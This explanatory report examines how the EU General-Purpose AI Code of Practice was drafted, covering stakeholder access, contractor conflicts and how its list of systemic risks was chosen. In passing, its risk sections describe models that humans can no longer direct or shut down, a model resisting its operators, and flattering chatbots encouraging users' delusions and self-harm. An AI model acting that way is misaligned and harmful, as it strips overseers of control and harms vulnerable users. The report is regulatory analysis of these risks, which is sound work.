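# Turning mass stakeholder consultation into technically precise AI safety obligations

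## What are these drafting processes, and what must they produce?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges the companies behind the most capable AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread through the EU's economy or society. That wording leaves somebody to decide which tests to run on a model, how thoroughly to run them, and what result should stop a release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how companies should carry out such requirements.

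The EU's lawmakers left the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts, serving as its chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from industry, academia and civil society. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting, according to *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024). The Safety and Security chapter, the longest of the Code's three, deals with systemic risk.

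### From the Act to the Code

According to the consolidated text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) carries the heavier duties if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. According to the lawmakers' reasoning on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, training compute is one relevant approximation of capability among others, and people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after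 its release.

Article 55 then imposes four duties on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, from a non-profit's online edition of the Act, gives the wording:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses (adversarial testing);
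- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Most of the difficulty comes from the terms "state of the art", "undue" and "adequate". A provider and a regulator can both accept the wording of Article 55 and still disagree about whether a particular model may be sold.

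Codes of practice under Article 56 are supposed to narrow that gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page, a code should cover the type and nature of the systemic risks, and the measures and procedures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators (specific, checkable signs that a company has carried out a measure) only "as appropriate". Article 56 does not require evaluation thresholds, meaning test results at which an obligation changes, so a code could omit them and still fit the article's wording.

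Under the same article, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". The article would also have let the Commission set common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

### What a signature proves

A provider that signs the Code, a signatory, may use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep their commitments under the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that don't sign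 it. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a company can sign only part of the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Signing the Code does not settle whether a company has obeyed the law, and even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own statement of objectives (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*). Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger legal effect. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. CSET's generally careful account of the Code credits it with this presumption, but Article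 55 gives that effect to harmonised standards alone. The recitals to the 2026 amendments to the Act confirm that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no such presumption (Council of the EU, 2026).

Those amendments also removed a way of strengthening a code. Until July 2026, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding executive measure. Under the new wording, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the Commission assesses whether a code adequately covers the Act's obligations and takes "utmost account" of the AI Board, in which the member states sit. The Commission and the Board had already endorsed the present Code as adequate in 2025.

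Vague wording became a greater financial risk in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

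### Codes, standards and scientific assessments

Appointing experts to write a code is one way of turning a broad consultation into a technical text, and it has two obvious rivals. The products differ:

- A code that appointed experts draft yields a set of commitments, which companies may sign and a regulator can then check.
- A standard that a committee adopts by consensus yields a technical specification, which companies can follow and which, if harmonised, brings the presumption of conformity.
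- A scientific assessment that governments approve, such as a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), yields a statement of what researchers know and how confident they are, and creates no duty for any company.

Legal force trades off against speed here. The Code's chairs finished in under ten months. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate branch of the Act, were meant to rely on standards, but the standards came late, so lawmakers postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Council of the EU's text also cites the late arrival of other guidance and of national authorities, so this episode alone does not show that committees are always too slow. Still, a drafter who wants the presumption of conformity may have to wait for it, and models keep changing in the meantime.

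The comparison also includes the IPCC because its assessments, at least in principle, separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about what to do. Drafters of a safety rule have to settle both what the evidence supports and what companies must do, and the two questions are easily confused. A participant who objects to a threshold may think the science behind it is wrong, or may accept the science but dislike the cost.

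### Three ways of being precise

People who ask for a "precise" rule often have a number in mind. A text can be precise in other ways, and it matters a great deal which one the drafters choose. Suppose that the worry is a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Three invented clauses show the options:

- *Fix a number:* "No provider may release a model that completes more than 20% of the attacks in the official test set."
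- *Prescribe a procedure:* "Before release, an outside team must spend thirty days attempting attacks with the unrestricted model and report to the regulator."
- *Require the company to set and justify its own number:* "Each provider must publish, before training, the success rate at which it would withhold a model, and its reasons."

The fixed number is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare two figures. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the rule is only as good as the test set, and a set that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may not do so next year. With a prescribed procedure, the inspector can verify that the thirty days took place, but it is harder to judge whether the team was any good, which is why procedural rules tend to fill up with phrases like "state of the art". Under the clause that leaves the number to the company,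 the inspector can check that the company chose a figure before seeing the results and gave reasons for it, but can't call the figure too high without some outside standard of acceptable risk.

All three forms occur in the EU's rules. The compute threshold in Article 51 is a fixed number. The Code also sets numbers, many of them deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) mentions two days for reporting a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, and five business days for giving the AI Office an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework. Much of the rest is procedure, such as listing possible risks, writing scenarios for them and running evaluations.

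The most important question is what level of risk should stop a release, and the Code leaves each company to answer it. Signatories define and justify measurable systemic risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must add safety margins in case a test has missed something or a safeguard fails, and they may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. CSET considers this a real constraint, because a company that has committed itself in advance cannot quietly raise its risk tolerance just before a launch. It also criticizes the Code for letting providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A signatory can therefore have a very precise obligation whose precise terms it wrote itself.

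A precise clause can still be lenient. A clause that forbids release above a 95% success rate is as precise as one that sets the limit at 20%, but it would allow almost any release.

### Capture, dilution and expert discretion

Critics suspect that companies distort texts like the Code, that compromise weakens those texts, or that unelected experts decide too much. Each suspicion is worth testing only if some evidence could count against it, and loose definitions make that impossible.

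*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under this definition, even a company comment that led to a trivial edit would count as capture, so a process that the law opens to companies could hardly avoid it. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a narrower sense, in which regulation shifts from the public interest towards the interests of specific groups. For a code of practice, it helps to narrow the term further, to cases where the regulated industry itself steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own.

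This charge of capture fails if companies asked for a change and did not get it, if the chairs had settled on the change before any company asked, or if people with no stake in the industry think the change improved the rule. The loss to the public is the hardest part to establish, because nobody has measured how much safety a given clause adds. A workable substitute is asking whether the clause still does what Article 55 requires and whether participants without a commercial interest objected to it. The charge does not require bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, and *Law Proofing the Future* describes how it can happen innocently when officials who know they lack expertise seek it from companies that have both the expertise and an interest in the outcome.

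Dilution is the loss of stringency or precision between one draft and the next, whatever the cause, so it can be identified by comparing the two drafts. If a limit rises from 20% to 30%, the rule becomes laxer but stays equally precise. If "20%" becomes "an appropriate level", the rule loses precision, and its strictness depends on who interprets "appropriate". A requirement has not been diluted if the later draft states it in fewer words or moves it to another clause without weakening it. Dilution is not necessarily harmful, because the earlier draft may have contained a requirement that no laboratory could meet or one that measured nothing useful.

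Expert discretion is the freedom of the experts drafting the text to choose among positions that the consultation left unresolved. They exercised it where participants disagreed, the Act did not settle the question, and the text adopts one position. They had no discretion on points where the comments converged or the Act determined the result, however important those points were. Some discretion is unavoidable when hundreds of people comment and a few write, so the complaint that experts had too much needs further support, such as evidence that nobody answerable to the public reviewed their choices. Discretion can also make a text stricter, if the experts side with the more cautious participants.

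These definitions matter most when the final text is vague. If a code requires only "appropriate evaluations", companies may have lobbied to remove a list of named tests. The drafters may have found that "appropriate" was the only word every side would tolerate. Or the experts, under no pressure, may have preferred flexibility because they feared a fixed list would become outdated. The text would be the same in each case, so readers can tell which one happened only from the record of who asked for what, and when.

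The science may also not yet support anything more exact, which would not be a failure of the drafting process. To defend a limit of 20% on a set of simulated attacks, a drafter needs evidence that models above the line are more dangerous in the real world than models below it. Such evidence was thin when the Code came out. CSET, drawing on an outside review of AI companies, reported that fewer than half of the firms described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and that even those tests appeared to lack validity, meaning they may not have measured what they were meant to measure. The thin evidence also makes the other explanations harder to rule out. A company that would dislike any limit can truthfully object that nobody knows where the limit should be, and an expert who has to write something will fall back on judgement.

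The immaturity of the science excuses some kinds of vagueness more than others. If nobody knows which test score indicates danger, drafters cannot responsibly set a threshold. They can still specify who tests the model, with what access, for how long, and who sees the results. If a code omits those details too, the state of the science is at best a partial explanation.

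## How did comments from a thousand participants reach the text of the EU code?

Several people handled each comment on the Code before it could change a clause. For example, a hypothetical small non-profit in Lisbon might believe that outside testers need at least thirty days with a model to find its dangerous abilities, and want the Code to state that number.

### Getting a seat

The European AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024 and closed it on 25 August. Under its *Call for expression of interest* (2024), a civil society organisation needed a presence in the EU, an entry in the Transparency Register (the public list of organisations that lobby the EU's institutions) and proof that it represented a wider group. The AI Office advised bodies that represented only themselves to work through a larger organisation. Academics and independent experts needed relevant expertise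 but no presence in Europe. Companies that develop models had to show existing or planned operations in the EU.

The AI Office also ran a consultation open to anyone with an interest in the Code. It closed in September with 427 submissions, and the chairs based the first draft on them, so the non-profit's best chance of influence may have come before there was any text to comment on. The Commission presented early results on 30 September at the opening plenary, an online meeting of all participants. These results already showed that model providers disagreed with other stakeholders, according to *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

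Participants could join any of four working groups. The AI Office put thirteen experts in charge of them:

- *Transparency and copyright:* Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert as co-chairs, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard.
- *Risk assessment, including evaluations:* Matthias Samwald, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl.
- *Technical risk mitigation:* Yoshua Bengio, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
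- *Internal risk management and governance:* Marietje Schaake, with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel.

Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl were responsible for comments about testing time. According to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Samwald researches medical AI in Vienna and Ziosi studies standards for advanced AI at Oxford. Zacherl helped build the research team of the UK's AI Safety Institute and had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

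The AI Office picked the thirteen chairs from volunteers. It looked for expertise, the ability to run a large discussion, and independence, which ruled out any financial interest that could affect their judgement. Candidates had to declare their interests, though the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations. Like the other participants, the chairs were unpaid.

The chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what others submitted. The final text was supposed to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. The call encouraged participants to look for common ground, but it gave them no vote and set no rule for cases where they found none, so in practice the chairs decided.

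### Three drafts and their deadlines

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | No separate figure |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None | None |

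The chairs gave the submission counts in the opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The first round had the tightest schedule. The working groups began to meet four days after the first draft was published, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the survey closed a week after the last of those meetings. The chairs published the second draft three weeks after comments closed, so they had to consider an average of about seventeen submissions a day, in addition to what they had heard in meetings.

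The second window was longer but ran across Christmas and the New Year. According to the schedule in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the risk assessment group met on the day written comments were due, and the governance group met a day later. Participants therefore had to submit written comments on the governance text before they could hear the chairs explain it.

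The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out about three weeks late. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that participants had no warning of the delay or of the draft's release. It relies on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. Both groups exist to oppose corporate influence, and many of their sources are anonymous, but nobody else has described the meetings in such detail. The groups also saw a complaint in which the European Writers' Council told the responsible commissioner that the procedure was "rushed".

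*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, mentions observers who praised the process for its inclusiveness but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers. A company with a policy department could assign a specialist to each working group, while many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

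Participants could not comment in writing on any new text after 30 March. The chairs then worked on the final version for more than three months and missed the legal deadline of 2 May, as the European Parliament's research service pointed out (EPRS, 2025). The non-profit first saw any changes from those months in the finished Code.

### The "open questions" boxes

In the first draft, the chairs inserted boxes of "open questions" for participants where they did not yet have a basis for a specific rule. One box concerned the criteria for calling a risk systemic. Others covered gaps in the measures, including the tiers of severity at which a company's duties should change.

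An open question calls for a different kind of comment than a draft clause does. If a draft clause requires ten days of outside testing, a non-profit can object that ten is too few, and a company can object that it is too many. If the chairs instead ask how long testers need, a useful answer contains evidence, such as logs from earlier tests in which testers were still finding new failures in the fourth week. Open questions therefore let the chairs admit a technical gap before anyone had a clause to defend, and ask hundreds of people for the missing data.

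The weakness is that the companies that build the models and the few institutes that examine them hold most of the test logs, and two weeks is too short for anyone else to run a study. A campaign group could still contribute arguments, published research or experience from another industry, but the regulated companies would often be the best-informed respondents on a question like testing time, and they have a stake in the answer.

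Without the replies to the boxes, a reader also cannot tell whether the chairs left the severity tiers to the companies because evidence was lacking or because they preferred to.

### Speaking to the chairs

Participants could comment in working group meetings as well as through survey forms. The meetings were all online, and participants could give spoken feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls, according to the Commission's notice on the second draft.

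Insiders described the process less generously to Corporate Europe Observatory. Participants submitted written questions in advance through Slido, an audience-polling tool, where others could upvote them. The organisers normally took the ten most popular and "sometimes" sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. To speak, they had to apply for a slot, in some cases before they had seen the document under discussion.

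Some such filter is unavoidable with hundreds of people on a call, but popularity is a poor one for technical drafting. Whether testers need ten days or thirty might interest only a dozen specialists, and their question would have to compete for votes with broad questions that everybody in the meeting understood.

The AI Office also invited companies that develop general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some drawn from the companies' own consultation submissions. The Chatham House rule applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly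 half, were US companies. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

There is a reasonable case for such workshops, since providers have to carry out the measures and know best which tests they can run. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber them, but developers could question the chairs directly while the Lisbon non-profit was collecting votes on Slido.

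The Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others, which is hard to reconcile with its own announcements offering providers the workshops in addition to their place in the plenary. It is harder to establish whether the extra access changed the text.

The charge of unequal access grew more serious towards the end. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleges that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. In late June, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission planned a workshop the following week to persuade companies to sign, with the final Code and the "benefits of signing" on the agenda. The Code came out on 10 July.

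Governments and legislators had their own meetings. The chairs presented the first draft to a steering group of national experts on 27 November 2024, outlined their work to the AI Board on 10 December, and appeared before a working group of the European Parliament the next day. Public bodies from outside the EU that work on AI risk could attend the plenary as observers.

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. The chairs had planned it to allow "more targeted interactions", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible. If she is right, a request for a firm thirty-day minimum came too late.

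### Who summarised the comments

Thirteen unpaid experts could hardly process hundreds of submissions in three weeks without help. In its call, the AI Office had said that contractors might assist by "consolidating inputs". It hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Insiders told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, collected questions for the meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Wavestone would not tell the group which tasks it performed.

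According to that account, the non-profit's argument may have reached the chairs as a line in someone else's summary. Even an accurate, unbiased line, such as "Several respondents ask for more specific rules on outside testing", would have left out both the number and the reason for it.

The campaigners objected to the contractors' other business. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code. Accenture, which works closely with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included all the largest US technology companies.

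The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. They argued that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. In 2020 the Ombudsman had warned about awarding policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned, which gave the groups a precedent of sorts. No outcome appears to be public. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman had three open inquiries on AI in the EU's administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none of them was about the contractors.

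The ties do not prove that anyone slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought they might be a political problem. To find out whether any summary was slanted, someone would have to compare the summaries with the original comments.

### What the participation figures count

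The official figures do not seem to match. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening plenary. In its notices on the second and third drafts, it cited around 1,000 stakeholders, including member states' representatives and observers. On publication day, the Commission put the total at "over 1,000" in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), but the AI Office put it at "1400+" in its farewell message to participants, which CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reproduced in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

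These numbers can all be correct if they count different things. The first is attendance at a single meeting. The last may include people who joined later or who only answered the opening consultation. Adding the 427 submissions to the 1,000 participants would give roughly 1,400, with some double counting. This is a guess, because the AI Office's message did not explain how it counted. The AI Office approved far fewer organisations, nearly 400 according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

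The message also mentions more than 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts. This figure probably counts forms, whereas the 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second probably count respondents. If the units were the same, the third draft would have needed over 900 submissions to make up the difference. The AI Office used several forms for the later drafts, one for general feedback and others for individual working groups. For the second draft, the Commission's files hold about 229 general forms and about 150 on risk assessment, which already come to more than 336.

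### What participants could not find out

If the next draft still contained no minimum testing time, the non-profit would want to know whether the chairs had rejected its proposal, misunderstood it or never seen it. The chairs described their changes in general terms, in opening statements and at a summary plenary after each round. The Commission's notices for the drafts list texts, summaries and question-and-answer pages, but no point-by-point reply to comments, and none seems to have appeared since. The IPCC, by contrast, requires its authors to respond to review comments.

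No full list of participants seems to have been published either. In its call, the AI Office had said only that it "might" publish names. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list without success, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The Commission had also promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. The Commission holds participant lists and the minutes of five workshops, which a researcher was still trying to obtain in early 2026 under the EU's law on access to documents.

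This secrecy was a choice, since the European Commission published the minutes of the first working group meetings and a participant list for its later code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Similar records for the General-Purpose AI Code would make it much easier to check who asked for which change. Without them, the public evidence consists largely of the drafts, leaked lobbying papers and the submissions that participants chose to publish.

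### Approval of the whole text

The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code as adequate only after it was published. The Commission issued its opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after it received the text and one day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Commission left the AI Board to issue a separate assessment and said that the Code would be monitored and might be adapted.

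The assessment let public authorities check what the experts had written, but gave them little control over its details. A member of the European Parliament later complained about a possible mismatch between the Act and the Code on energy data. In that case, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission took the position that it could only find the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole, and could not amend it. On that view, to add a minimum testing time to the text at this stage, the non-profit would have had to persuade the Commission to reject all three chapters.

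## How did the EU code settle what counts as a systemic risk?

The chairs partly settled the question by naming four risks that every signatory has to assess. They left each company to determine whether its model poses any other systemic risks, and the legal definition of systemic risk is still ambiguous.

### One definition, two readings

The definition comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, the final text, reprint it above their own list of risks. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

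- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

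If hundreds of recruitment tools run on a model that ranks women's job applications below men's, a broad reading of the definition counts this as a systemic risk because the model harms a fundamental right on a very large scale. A frontier reading does not, because older and weaker models do the same thing and the risk is therefore not specific to advanced capabilities.

A good textual argument for the frontier reading is that the words "specific to" exclude nothing if any large-scale harm counts. The chairs took this view, and in their closing statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. There is also a practical argument, since Article 55 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. If a less advanced model can do the same damage, rules for the most advanced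 ones leave much of that damage unaddressed. A law that covers every recruitment tool, whatever model it runs on, would protect the women in the example better.

Supporters of the broad reading can point to the second condition. Lawmakers put fundamental rights in the definition, next to safety and public security, and a reading that never lets them count would also leave those words without effect. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit, adds that Recital 110 of the Act, which guides interpretation but imposes no duty, gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. In practice, only the developer can fix a model for everyone who uses it. A firm that buys a recruitment tool can't retrain the underlying model, and every product that runs on a biased model may inherit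 the bias.

Neither argument is complete. A risk must meet all three conditions, so a harm to fundamental rights still has to be specific to advanced capabilities, and including rights in the definition doesn't show that discrimination meets that condition. But "specific to" could mean either that only advanced models pose the risk or that they make it considerably worse, and the Act doesn't define how much worse it would have to be.

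### From six named risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic, before the chairs had published any criteria for inclusion. In the open questions below the list, the chairs asked participants for such criteria and for risks to add, but not for risks to remove.

| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, Mar 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
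|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
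| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Company must consider it, then decide |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the considerations the chairs used to draw up their list of systemic risks. Some came from Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Others described the harm, such as how fast it occurs and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model developer can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to do so.

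They also split the taxonomy into five compulsory "selected" risks and a list of "additional risks for consideration", such as major accidents, privacy infringements and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Signatories had to consider the additional risks but did not necessarily have to treat them as systemic. Large-scale discrimination was still compulsory in this draft, and the chairs moved it to the additional list in the next one. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank, wrongly places that change in this draft.

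In the third draft, it joined privacy and freedom of expression on the optional list. Signatories had to take up a risk from that list only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities and they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it. In the draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better, including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms and the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems.

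The chairs changed their criteria in the same draft, and their choice largely determined which risks made the list. They deleted the practical considerations, reasoning that these might change and might depend on a company's circumstances. Discrimination had done better on those considerations than loss of control, since researchers have tested models for bias for years and developers can run many of the tests themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, described cyber offence in *EU AI Act* (2025) as by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks and loss of control as closer to science fiction. But loss of control does better than discrimination on the frontier test, because a model needs advanced abilities to resist its operators but not to rank women lower.

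This was largely a matter of expert discretion, and participants disagreed about which risks should be optional. Hugging Face wanted three of the four remaining risks on the optional list, at least until the next review, while civil society groups wanted fundamental rights taken off it. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), these groups warned that the Code would be unfit as a model for later standards if it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. They also argued that it departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which recognises such risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, was also one of the Code's chairs. Company lobbying on discrimination may also have influenced the result.

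The chairs' appeal to other laws has since weakened. They did not name discrimination when they made it, but discrimination was the only risk removed from the compulsory list in that draft. Lawmakers have postponed some of the Act's rules, including those for AI in employment and credit assessment, to December 2027, as National Law Review reports, while the systemic-risk duties kept their original timetable. Until then, data protection and equality law still apply to a biased recruitment tool, but the AI Act's rules for such tools do not.

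Automated AI research attracted less attention. The first draft treated it as a separate risk because it might greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. From the second draft onwards, the chairs treated it as one way of losing control. In the final text, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and models that create or improve other models are a possible cause. If a company's model doubled the pace of its research while staff could still switch it off, the first draft would have required the company to assess the acceleration itself. Under the final text, the company can argue that humans still control the model, although it must consider the ability to automate research as a potential source of risk.

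The chairs also redefined manipulation several times. Their first version included even the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The third covered only manipulation that pushes people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes large-scale harm. The final version covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, but the distortion must be strategic and target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

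### What the final text requires

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 count as systemic for every model that the chapter covers. A company that thinks its model useless to a bomb-maker still has to assess the possibility, though a simple method is enough if it conclusively rules the danger out. For all other risks, the company runs a search:

1. It lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
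2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

The final code is stricter on this point than the third draft, which let a company stop once it foresaw no further problem. The company must now search for risks and draw on a long list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power.

Torchio and Goodger go further and welcome a final version that "does not distinguish between systemic risks" and has dropped the old taxonomy. Appendix 1 contradicts both claims. It stipulates that the four specified risks are systemic, whereas discrimination is systemic only if the company concludes that it is. Their description is partly true, because a company has to write scenarios for and analyse every systemic risk it identifies by either route. They also recommend adding discrimination to the appendix,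 but Appendix 1.1 already lists it as an example, though it is not one of the four specified risks.

### Mental health as a test case

Public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. Torchio and Goodger think it particularly relevant because conversations with flattering chatbots have in some cases led to delusions and even self-harm. When a company is about to release a model that will run in its own chatbot and in dozens of companion apps, much depends on the company's own analysis of this risk.

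The company can hardly leave this risk off its list. Besides the examples, it has to consider published research, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office. It would therefore have to consider a case of self-harm linked to a competitor's chatbot.

The next step is to compare the risk with the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2, which repeat the conditions of Article 3(65):

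- *Significant impact on the EU market:* probably yes, if millions of Europeans use the model, since the definition covers harm to public health.
- *Spread at scale along the value chain:* yes, because all the companion apps run on the same model.
- *Specific to high-impact capabilities:* here the company and its critics would probably part ways.

The company could run the same thousand simulated conversations with a distressed user on its new model and on a much weaker model from three years ago. If both models encourage the user's delusion in 5% of the conversations, the company can reasonably argue that the flattery comes from training models to please people and has little to do with advanced capabilities. A psychiatrist might reply that the same 5% does far more harm with the new model, because it remembers earlier conversations and is engaging enough that people talk to it for hours.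 The Code provides no way to decide between these arguments.

Appendix 1.2 also lists six contributing characteristics, such as whether a risk grows with the model's reach, how fast it materialises and how hard the damage is to reverse. Harm to mental health grows with reach and can be irreversible in the worst cases, but it less clearly materialises fast. The Code does not weight these characteristics or set a minimum number that a risk must have.

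One of the six contributing characteristics is that the risk increases with capability or may emerge at the frontier. If "specific to high-impact capabilities" meant only that a risk emerges at the frontier, as the chairs read it, this characteristic would be redundant. That is weak evidence against their reading, although the overlap may just be loose drafting.

The company then decides whether the risk is systemic. If it decides that it is, it has to develop scenarios, evaluate the model and determine whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the chapter requires no such analysis, and the AI Office would have to challenge the company's reasoning. The Office does have some influence beforehand, because a company would find it harder to quickly dismiss a risk such as chatbots' effect on mental health after the Office had publicly warned about it.

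A chatbot that flatters whoever uses it isn't obviously engaged in strategic distortion, so critics might struggle to bring the case under harmful manipulation, which is a compulsory category. If the risk had involved a biological weapon, the company would have had no choice about whether to treat it as systemic.

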